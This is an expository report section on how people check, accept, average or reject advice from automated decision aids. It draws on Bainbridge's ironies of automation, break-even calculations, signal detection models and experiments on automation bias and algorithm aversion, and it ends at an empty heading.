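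Even a user with plenty of authority and a simple answer may not be competent to check it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about operators in automated factories and aircraft. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly.

Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". When someone can specify a decision completely, a computer makes it faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't follow along to confirm that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate for these decisions, the operator's judgment is a poor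 test of the computer's decisions, and it is unclear which should prevail when the two disagree.

Speed is less of a problem for a surgeon with an hour to spare than for an operator with a few seconds. The surgeon could even repeat the Leeds program's multiplication by hand if given the likelihood ratios. Competence is still a problem, but how much of one depends on what the person knows. A surgeon who recognises a condition outside the program's seven categories has good grounds for rejecting its diagnosis, even with a worse overall record than the program's. Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the person checking has only the same facts as the computer and is worse at combining them.

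As a remedy, she proposed that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. An operator who disagrees with the computer can then trace back through its decisions, see how far they agree with it, and dispute a single step, which neither the surgeon nor the circuit designer could do.

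### Redoing the decision as a check

Without such a trace, the user can still check the program by solving the problem independently and comparing the two answers. If a diagnosis takes the surgeon 20 minutes and entering the findings takes 5, this check takes 25 minutes, which is longer than working without the program. If the answers agree, the surgeon gains some confidence but does the same thing as before. If they differ, the surgeon has two diagnoses and can examine the reasoning behind only their own.

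Bainbridge mentions a study that Ephrath described at a 1980 symposium, in which performance was worse with a computer's help. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

Woods compared this arrangement to backup equipment. Two identical pumps are redundant because they do the same job in the same way, while a pump and a raised water tank are diverse because they do it in different ways. A surgeon who redoes the diagnosis from the same form is closer to a second pump. Repeating the diagnosis may catch a lapse of memory or a careless inference, and Woods accepted that redundancy might suit a task where people were inconsistent. But if someone wrote the wrong finding on the form, the program and the surgeon can both be wrong for the same reason.

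Redoing a decision also takes a skill that can fade when a program makes the decision every day. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute, because trainees without practice don't understand much of it and soon forget it. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

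A person who takes over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system and suddenly has to act knows much less about the state of the process. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, which would have kept them in practice.

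Users get less practice as a program becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. It is less clear how far this applies to surgeons who use a diagnostic program. They still examine the patients and often see during the operation whether they or the program was right, so they lose less practice and feedback than a machine operator or a planner who only approves finished schedules.

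### Exceptions to the two-way choice

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the example of a program that reports whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", the user has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the user can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, it may take an enormous search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a colouring means looking once at each connection. The dual prices in linear programming also let a user check a production plan, within the limits of the model.

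Often, a check can confirm a right answer but can't show that none exists. A path that runs into a wall shows that the program made a mistake, but not that the maze has no exit. The circuit designer could easily verify a complete layout, but seeing that wires are missing doesn't prove that a complete layout is impossible or help the designer place them. Many important decisions have no such check. Fok and Weld give the examples of medical applications and predictions of reoffending, where a list of influential factors describes how the program reached its answer but doesn't confirm that the answer is right.

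Checking an answer can take a lot of work, even in mathematics. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes researchers using an AI model to construct a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a standard machine-learning method. They found that using the model mostly shifted human effort from producing arguments to verifying them, and that verifying them took considerable work and its own kind of expertise.

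Users can compromise when the advice is a number. If a program forecasts sales of 1,400 units and the manager expects 1,000, the manager can plan for 1,200, and averaging often cancels part of the error. The manager must first make an independent estimate, though a rough one may be enough. Averaging does not correct errors common to both forecasts, such as leaving out the effect of a coming strike.

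Few other kinds of advice have a useful midpoint. A surgeon either operates or doesn't, and averaging two circuit layouts doesn't produce a layout. Production plans are a partial exception. In the workshop that makes desks and cabinets, a plan halfway between the manager's and the program's stays within both limits but earns £500 less than the program's.

A surgeon can still treat the program's diagnosis as one more piece of evidence, as Woods recommended, and combine it with the examination before choosing. To do this well, the surgeon has to know how much that evidence is worth. Woods notes that its value falls quickly if the program is biased towards or against particular answers, even when it otherwise distinguishes cases well.

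It can be reasonable to accept unexplained advice from a system with a known track record. This works best when similar cases recur and the user soon learns how each one turned out. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* reports that full automation is often the best solution for rigid tasks with a low chance of failure, but advises against high levels of automation where conditions keep changing. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought the lack of stated reasons might not matter in plants of moderate size and risk, because staff met the same situations often enough to learn the reasons from experience.

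A good overall record can hide poor performance on unusual cases. Suppose a program is right in 190 of 200 ordinary cases and 2 of 10 unusual ones. Its overall score is 91 percent, and a user who knows only that score will also accept its advice on the unusual cases, where it is wrong four times in five. A user who has watched the program for years may have learned which cases it handles badly and can reject its advice on those alone, but users get the least experience with rare cases.

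The user can also ask someone else. A second surgeon who examines the patient may notice something the form left out, and can explain their opinion. Two advisers who are each wrong in 10 cases out of 100 will both be wrong in about 1 if their errors are unrelated, but in all 10 if they make the same errors, in which case their agreement is worthless as a check. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about AI models that check their own output, which can't detect the errors they make consistently.

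A second opinion also takes somebody's time. *Alignment Debt* (2025) counts consulting several models or asking local experts among the burdens that unreliable AI imposes on its users. The adviser must also know the subject. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a senior researcher may easily assess a result from a familiar method but lack the knowledge to judge one from another field. It recommends holding such results back until a suitable reviewer has examined them. A surgeon on night duty may have no such reviewer to call, and a patient's inflamed appendix can burst before one is available.

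## When it pays to accept, judge or ignore advice

A surgeon with nobody to consult can accept everything the program recommends, ignore it and diagnose every patient alone, or judge each piece of advice and reject whatever looks wrong. At a 1989 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, Lehner and colleagues showed that judging can easily leave users worse off than having no program, even if the program alone is much more accurate than they are. Judging seems safest because it appears to keep the program's correct answers and remove its mistakes.

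### An aid that is right 70 percent of the time

In one example, the aid is right in 70 percent of cases and the unaided user in 60 percent. Suppose the user can't tell good advice from bad and accepts half of it at random. Out of 100 pieces of advice, the user accepts 50, and 35 of those are right. The user rejects the other 50 and finds the right answer in 40 percent of them, which adds 20. The total is 55 right answers, fewer than the aid's 70 or the 60 the user would have got alone.

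Real users don't toss a coin, so the calculation needs a way to represent discrimination. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy and *r* the user's accuracy after rejecting advice. Let *h* be the chance that the user accepts a correct piece of advice, and *f* the chance that they accept a wrong one. The share of cases that end with the right answer is

ah + r[a(1 − h) + (1 − a)(1 − f)].

The first term is the correct advice that the user accepts. The square brackets contain all the advice that the user rejects, both correct and wrong, and the user gets a fraction r of those decisions right. Wrong advice that the user accepts adds nothing.

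A user who accepts 70 percent of the correct advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice can partly tell them apart, but scores 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.658, which is below the 0.70 from accepting everything. (The paper later prints this score as 0.68, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) A user who accepts 90 percent of the correct advice and 10 percent of the wrong advice scores 0.766, which is better than accepting everything.

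### The break-even condition

Somewhere between those two users is the point where judging starts to pay. The following derivation is this report's own. Judging beats accepting everything if

ah + r[a(1 − h) + (1 − a)(1 − f)] > a.

Subtracting ah from both sides leaves a(1 − h) on the right, which is the correct advice that the user rejected. Collecting the terms in (1 − h) and dividing gives

(1 − f)/(1 − h) > a(1 − r)/[r(1 − a)].

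The left side is how many times more likely the user is to reject wrong advice than correct advice. In the example, the right side is 0.7 × 0.6 divided by 0.4 × 0.3, or 3.5. The user with h = 0.7 and f = 0.3 has a ratio of only 2.3, while the user with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has a ratio of 9. Equivalently, the user's accuracy after rejecting advice has to be higher than the share of rejected advice that was correct. In every 100 cases, the first user rejects 21 correct and 21 wrong pieces of advice, so half of the rejected advice was correct, but the user's replacement answers are correct only 40 percent of the time.

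A user who is equally good at recognising correct and wrong advice has to sort 78 percent of it correctly before judging each piece gives better results than accepting everything. Between 59 and 78 percent, judging is better than working alone but worse than accepting everything. In that range, a hospital that compared its surgeons' results before and after installing the program would see an improvement, but might not notice that the surgeons would have done even better by accepting all of the program's advice.

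The condition is harder to meet when the aid is more accurate, because more of the advice that looks wrong is right. The Leeds program was correct in 91.8 percent of patients. To be right half the time when rejecting its diagnoses, a surgeon has to be about 11 times more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis than a correct one.

Ignoring the aid makes sense when it is less accurate than the user. Suppose the aid is right 60 percent of the time and the user 70 percent, and that the user's accuracy drops to 50 percent on the cases where they reject the advice. Judging the advice then beats the user's own 70 percent only if they sort more than 80 percent of it correctly, and a user who can't do that is better off without the aid.

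Counting how often people accept advice doesn't measure how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a program that is right in 66.7 percent of cases and whose users accept 66.7 percent of its recommendations. The users can be right every time if they override only the wrong recommendations, but they are right in only 33.3 percent of cases if they override only correct ones.

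### What a rejection is worth

The 40 percent is the least secure number in the original example, and a more generous assumption than it looks. A user who accepts half the advice at random rejects 35 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. If rejecting an answer means choosing a different one, the user can be right in at most those 15 cases, or 30 percent of the rejections. To reach 40 percent, the user must sometimes redo the decision and arrive back at the answer they rejected, which people do.

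It also seems unlikely that r would stay at 40 percent as the user's discrimination improves. If most of the advice a user rejects is wrong, the user has more to gain from each rejection. A yes/no decision, such as whether to operate, is the clearest case, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. The table compares the original assumption with a yes/no decision and with a user who is as accurate after rejecting as when working alone.

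| User's treatment of the advice | Right 40% of the time after rejecting | Right 60% of the time after rejecting | Yes/no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half at random | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| h = 0.7, f = 0.3 | 0.658 | 0.742 | 0.70 |
| h = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.90 |

Accepting advice at random gives worse results than the aid in every column. A user who judges advice moderately well does worse than the aid, better or equally well, depending on what happens after a rejection. So the warning holds for users who can barely tell good advice from bad, but how good a user's judgment must be to improve on the aid depends on the task.

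The formula also leaves out the possibility that the user and the aid find the same cases difficult. The user with h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, who is right in 60 percent of cases alone, scores 0.742 if the two make unrelated errors. But if the user would also get wrong every case the aid gets wrong, the user's 60 correct answers in 100 all fall among the aid's 70. The user then gets 18 cases right after rejecting 21 correct pieces of advice, and none after rejecting 21 wrong ones. Adding the 49 correct pieces of advice the user accepts gives 49 + 18 = 67, so the score falls to 0.67. Lehner and colleagues also give an example of correlated errors, but it also changes the baseline, so it does not isolate the effect.

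In that extreme case, a user who spotted every mistake the aid made would still have no better answer to put in its place, and could at best equal the aid's 0.70. Recognising bad advice helps only users who can act on it, for example by calling a colleague or ordering another test.

Accuracy is also a crude measure when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the program recommends waiting for 100 patients, 10 of whom have an inflamed appendix, and use the invented harms from earlier: 40 units for waiting with an inflamed appendix and 10 for operating on a healthy one. A surgeon who accepts all the advice is right for 90 patients and does 400 units of harm. Another surgeon overrides the program for 25 patients, 8 of whom have appendicitis. This surgeon is right for only 81 patients but does 250 units of harm, from 17 unnecessary operations and 2 missed cases. Under the break-even condition,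 the second surgeon should have accepted all the advice, which would have done 150 more units of harm.

A user who accepts all advice also loses any advantage they have over the program on unusual cases. The program described earlier was right in 190 of 200 ordinary cases and 2 of 10 unusual ones. If its user is right in 6 of those 10 unusual cases, accepting its advice only on ordinary cases gives 196 correct answers instead of 192. The user has to recognise which cases are unusual but doesn't have to judge individual answers.

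### The condition in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive a version of the break-even condition for yes/no decisions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that the program is more accurate than the person, and that when both give the same answer, that answer is final. Under those assumptions, the pair is more accurate than either member alone if and only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where they keep their own answer. Campagner and colleagues call this "Human Correction".

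They checked it against data from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a program's answer (a simulated one in most of the studies) and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, radiologists alone were right 76 percent of the time and the program 80 percent. When the program disagreed with them, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times and were right 202 times. Their final decisions were right 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than their own first answers but less often than the program's.

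The condition failed in four of the seven studies, and in all four the program was more accurate than the clinicians. In the other three, the final decisions were more accurate than those of either the program or the clinicians alone, but the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the program. So no study showed clinicians improving on a program that was more accurate than they were. In all seven, though, clinicians did better with the program than without it.

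A stronger program is right in more of its disagreements with clinicians, so clinicians with the same skill at spotting errors would meet the condition against a weak program and fail it against a strong one. The counts behind the four failures therefore don't establish what Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap", in which a strong program erodes people's willingness or ability to correct it.

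### A machine and a person in series

Users need some basis for telling correct advice from wrong advice. Suppose a surgeon facing a yes/no decision has an opinion that is right 60 percent of the time, and accepts the program's answer only when it matches that opinion. If the two make unrelated errors, the surgeon accepts 60 percent of the correct advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice, and scores 0.60, the same as if they had ignored the program. To benefit from the program, the surgeon has to accept its answer in doubtful cases and override it only when the evidence against it is strong.

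Signal detection theory treats the evidence about each patient as a position on a scale. Patients with appendicitis tend to be higher on the scale than patients without it, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The observer picks a cutoff and diagnoses appendicitis in everyone above it. If half the patients have the disease and both mistakes are equally bad, the best cutoff is midway between the averages, and an observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69 percent of the time.

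In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin applied signal detection theory to a machine and a person deciding one after the other. In their model, as described by Bartlett and McCarley (2017) in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, the machine answers first, and the person's cutoff then depends on that answer. For example, a surgeon needs weaker evidence to operate if the machine's answer is "appendicitis" than if it is "not appendicitis".

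The size of the shift depends on how reliable the program is, and *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas. If the program and the surgeon both have a d′ of 1, the surgeon should lower the cutoff by 0.8 after "appendicitis" and raise it by 0.8 after "not appendicitis". Of every 100 patients with appendicitis, the program identifies 69, and the surgeon agrees about 62 of them. The surgeon also catches 12 of the 31 that the program misses. Together they identify 74, compared with 69 for either one alone.

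Judging five more patients in 100 correctly is close to the best case. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the highest sensitivity (d′) that a person and an aid can reach together when the aid gives a yes/no answer. If each has a d′ of 1, together they reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has 1, they reach only about 2.06, which raises the share of correct decisions from 84 to 85 percent. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good, and a much weaker partner adds almost nothing.

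The surgeon can easily lose more than that by giving the aid the wrong weight. Suppose the aid has a d′ of 2, and the surgeon shifts the cutoff in the right direction but only half as far as they should. The pair is then right 82 percent of the time, two points below the aid alone. With an equally sensitive aid, shifting half as far as they should still gives 73 percent, well above the 69 percent either gets alone. Meyer and Kuchar also found that pairs of similar sensitivity are not prone to this loss. Their review of earlier experiments suggests that the loss matters in practice, since people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

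In Lehner's example, an aid that is right 70 percent of the time and a user who is right 60 percent have sensitivities of about 1 and 0.5. Even if the user weighed every piece of advice perfectly, the pair would do less than one percentage point better than the aid in a yes/no decision. The 0.766 in the earlier calculation requires a user who is mediocre at the task but excellent at recognising mistakes in someone else's answer. That can happen when answers are easier to check than to find, as with the path through the maze, but a surgeon who has only a weaker version of the program's evidence can't recognise its mistakes that well.

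As Meyer and Kuchar point out, these figures also assume that the program and the person have unrelated information. The real gains will often be smaller because the two share information, as when the surgeon reads the same form as the program. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, the pair does better than either the person or the program alone only within a range of program accuracy, which narrows as their information overlaps more. With enough overlap, a weak program does more harm than good because people misuse it, and a strong program does better without them.

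*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) used signal detection theory to analyse alarms in factories, aircraft and power plants, where the machine and the operator receive partly correlated information. It found that designers usually set an alarm for the best balance of hits and false alarms from the machine alone, which is not the best setting for the machine and operator together.

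An operator who looks at a reading only when the alarm sounds shows why. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 readings are faults and the alarm has a d′ of 2. With the cutoff midway, it flags 84 of the faults and about 143 normal readings. The operator misses the other 16 faults, however skilled they are. A lower cutoff flags 98 faults, but also 450 normal readings. An operator with time to examine all 548 alarms can catch more faults at this setting, but a busy one may start dismissing alarms without looking. The right setting therefore depends on the operator's workload, which a test of the alarm alone would not measure. Woods cites this work and Robinson and Sorkin's as evidence that a joint system can perform much better or much worse than its machine alone.

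### Averaging two estimates

Averaging the manager's sales forecast with the program's can cancel much of the error. Suppose each forecast is equally likely to be 100 units too high or 100 too low, and their errors are unrelated. Half the time, both forecasts miss in the same direction and their average is also off by 100. The other half of the time, one is too high and the other too low, so the errors cancel exactly. The average error, ignoring its direction, falls from 100 units to 50.

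Forecast errors usually vary in size, so statisticians summarize them with the square root of the average squared error. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates divides that figure by the square root of 2, so a typical error of 100 units falls to 71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 87, and if they are identical, averaging doesn't reduce it.

A plain average can also make the forecast worse. If the program's typical error is 100 units and the manager's is 200, averaging their forecasts gives a typical error of 112, which is worse than the program's alone. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the manager should give the program's forecast four times as much weight as their own, which reduces the error to 89. A plain average beats the program alone only if the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the program's.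 Still, unlike in the yes/no case, a manager who is noticeably worse than the program can improve the forecast without having to recognise when the program is wrong.

If a diagnostic program reports how strong its evidence is, instead of only "appendicitis", the surgeon can combine that with the strength of their own evidence. Meyer and Kuchar give the highest possible combined sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities. For a program and a surgeon who each have a d′ of 1, that is 1.41, or 76 percent correct. With only the bare answer, they could reach 74 percent. Reporting the strength of the evidence therefore adds at most two correct diagnoses in 100, if the surgeon uses it perfectly.

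Bartlett and McCarley tested whether people use such numbers. In three experiments, participants judged whether images of mixed dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with and without an aid that they knew was right 93 percent of the time. They were right about 84 percent of the time alone and about 90 percent with the aid, so they would have done better to copy its every answer. In two of the experiments the aid gave its strength of evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", and in the other it gave only the colour. The number made no detectable difference. Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, so a plain probability might still have helped them.

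### Why a fixed rule can't replace judgment

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule such as "follow whoever is more confident" can safely replace this judging, even if both parties give calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the answer is yes in 90 percent of the cases where someone says 90 percent.

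Imagine that a program and a surgeon each give a probability of appendicitis of either 90 or 40 percent for 100 patients:

| Program | Surgeon | Patients | With appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 |

The program and the surgeon are both perfectly calibrated. The program gives 50 patients a 90 percent probability of appendicitis, and 45 of them have it. It gives the other 50 a probability of 40 percent, and 20 of them have it. The same is true of the surgeon. If each diagnoses appendicitis whenever the probability is above half, each is right for 75 patients. Following the more confident of the two gives the wrong answer in all ten disagreements and is right for only 70 patients. Averaging the probabilities does no better, since 90 and 40 average to 65, which is still above half. In this hospital, the more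 confident judgment in a disagreement leaves out something that the other takes into account, and this can't be learned from either one's record alone.

Peng and colleagues show that an example like this exists for every fixed rule that sometimes follows one party and sometimes the other. A rule can guarantee that the pair never does worse than its less accurate member only if it essentially always follows the same party. Combining opinions can still work, but calibrated probabilities alone are not enough to guarantee it. A guarantee requires something more, such as independence between the two parties' errors, or records showing which of them tends to be right when they disagree. The surgeon in the table could have found the pattern by reviewing past disagreements with the program.

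The theorem allows one exception, for a party who is completely certain, because a calibrated party is right whenever it is certain. A hospital could let the program decide by default and ask the surgeon to override it only for obvious errors. For example, a surgeon who knows that another hospital has already removed the patient's appendix can reject "appendicitis, 90 percent" outright. A surgeon who is only 95 percent sure has no such guarantee, because 95 percent may be too high in the cases where the surgeon disagrees with the program.

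## What users did with the advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment with students in a simulated cockpit. The students could be certain when a computer's prompt was wrong, and safely overrule it, because their gauges were always accurate and the experimenters had told them so. When the prompt contradicted the gauges, they still followed the prompt about two times in three. *Automation bias* means following a computer's prompts, or doing nothing because it gives none, instead of checking the other evidence at hand.

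In other experiments, many people preferred their own judgment to a rule or model that predicted better than they did, a reluctance called *algorithm aversion*. Users thus both accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, and which mistake they made depended largely on the circumstances.

### Wrong prompts in a simulated cockpit

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Half worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned this group that the computer could miss events or give wrong prompts, and it did each six times.

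Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the overall scores and the number of errors. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| Events | Correct without the computer | Correct with the computer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| 6 with no prompt | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

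The computer made the students better overall. In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues write that participants without the computer outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the computer failed, not of the whole session. A correct prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and a failure lowered it by about 52, so one failure cancelled the benefit of about four correct prompts. If students kept behaving the same way, the computer would stop improving their overall performance once it failed on one event in five.

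A student who did exactly what the computer recommended would have scored 88. The students had perfect gauges in front of them and scored 88.7, hardly better than the computer alone. They ignored about a third of the wrong prompts and caught more than half of the events that the computer missed, so they weren't obeying it blindly, but they also failed on about five of the events for which it had given a correct prompt.

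The students underestimated the computer's reliability, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain the result very well. They guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, and their estimate of its recommendations' accuracy was too low by about as much. Students who thought it gave more wrong prompts tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between following wrong prompts and agreeing that the computer let them "off-load responsibility" for the events. They answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

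The scores also can't show whether a student who followed a wrong prompt had looked at the gauges. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form, in which people don't consult the evidence that contradicts the computer, from a strong form, in which they know about that evidence and follow the computer anyway. The joystick task needed constant attention, so the weak form is likely here. But making the gauge easier to see wouldn't help a student who saw a normal reading and still pressed the button.

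Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. With the usual instructions, students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong prompts. Those who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.59. Telling students that they must verify every prompt made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt or having students work in pairs. None of these measures reduced how many events students missed when the computer gave no prompt.

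Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes another simulation, in which professional pilots did no better. The experimenters reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire, then displayed a false fire message during the flight. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

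### A poor route between two storms

A prompt to press a button leaves little to think about. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave people a much harder decision and had them think aloud while they made it. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to change the route of an aircraft that was heading into bad weather. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, ten pilots to a version:

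- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route from point to point and the program worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With the automatic version, the program suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared, and the pilot could still use both of the other tools.

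All the pilots worked through the same four cases. The researchers chose the third to expose a weakness in the program, which treated weather forecasts as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily grow and merge. A western route was better. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three with the constraints version and four with the automatic version.

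Layton and colleagues stress that a design could lead 40 percent of pilots to choose a poor plan, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. One pilot in ten chose the same plan without any suggestion from the system, a difference of three people between the groups. If the versions of the system made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 30 percent of the time.

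Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out detailed routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of those who sketched. Several pilots with the automatic version ruled out the western route only because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight, which other pilots avoided by changing altitude. The pilots who ruled out the western route then took the program's eastern route by default, without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

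These pilots had redone much of the decision and still ended up with the program's answer. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for that, and Alberdi (2009) objects to the term for a similar reason. The word implies that people trust the machine too much, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

The first case shows one of those causes. The program suggested a reasonable route north of a storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion took it. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed further from the storm. Pilots who sketched had to zoom in and choose each leg. At one point they had to choose between turning south close to the forecast storm and carrying on past it, which made them wonder whether the storm might move. Pilots who received a finished route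 mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

Sketching also led some pilots to worse routes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south around a storm into headwinds, and three of them had never looked at the winds. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with the other versions went north. In the San Antonio case, one pilot who sketched flew all the way round the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. So the program's suggestions saved time and fuel when its weather model was good enough, but discouraged pilots from questioning the forecast when it wasn't.

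### Abandoning a better rule

Users sometimes reject advice that is more accurate than their own judgment. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) summarises an example from *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986). Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which of them had won honours. One group had a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time. The experimenters told them how accurate it was and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Those without a bonus mostly used the formula and were right 66 percent of the time. Those who earned ten cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and were right 63 percent of the time.

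Since each prediction was yes or no, every departure from the formula either corrected an error or created one. A score of 63 percent means that departures created seven more errors than they corrected per 100 predictions. These participants fell well short of the break-even condition for judging advice case by case. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that the money made people try harder, which led them to add their own judgment to a formula that was more accurate without it.

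Participants could see exactly how this formula turned grades into a prediction, so a lack of explanation can't be why they gave it up. They could probably also see what it left out, and its 70 percent success rate left many wrong predictions to improve on.

Later experiments used a model whose workings people could not see. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that most people were willing to use a statistical model's forecasts if they had not seen it perform. People who had seen it perform were more reluctant, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

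In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept such a model if they could alter its answers. The 288 participants in the first study used nine facts about each of 20 high school students to predict how the student had ranked on a mathematics test, from 0 to 100. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A model built from the records of thousands of other students was available, and the experimenters said that it missed by 17.5 points on average. Like the Leeds program, the model used figures calculated from past records and gave no reasons for individual answers.

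Most participants had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. Among those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could change each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73 percent among those who could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Both groups that could make changes predicted more accurately than the group that couldn't, because fewer of their members chose their own forecasts.

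A second study with 816 people reduced the permitted adjustment. When the forecasts were fixed, 47 percent chose the model. When people could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 percent. People seem to have wanted some say in the answer more than the power to correct it, since those allowed 2 points changed forecasts by 1.33 on average, and even changing every forecast by the full 2 points in the right direction would only have reduced the average error from 17.5 to 15.5.

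Letting users adjust the model's answer by up to 2 points is an easy way for a hospital or firm to get a good model used. It is less useful to someone who needs to catch the model's serious mistakes, because the limit prevents nearly all the corrections that would matter, along with the harmful ones.

People are also reluctant to use formulas outside experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues cite one survey in which 31 percent of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make predictions about patients, and another in which many of 240 firms made forecasts without them. Such surveys don't show how many of those who didn't use algorithms had a suitable model available and rejected it.

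### How far people move towards a number

When people compromise with a numerical forecast, the usual measure is the weight they give to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a manager expects to sell 1,000 units, sees a forecast of 1,400 and settles on 1,100, the weight given to the forecast is 100/400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the forecast, 1 means accepting it fully, and 0.5 means averaging it with the manager's original estimate.

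Using this kind of measure, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The apparent conflict with algorithm aversion reflects a difference in the choice people faced. In the experiments on aversion, they could usually fall back on their own forecasts. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another adviser's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

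In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, one group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they wanted. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 points on average, compared with 18.7 points for people who forecast without seeing it. By this rough measure, the advice closed a little over half the gap, about as much as plain averaging would. Nobody in this group had an average error above 28 points, although some of those who relied on their own forecasts did. The group saw the model's forecast before forming an opinion, so they may have adjusted from it rather than averaged it with a separate estimate.

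### Technicians who kept diagnosing

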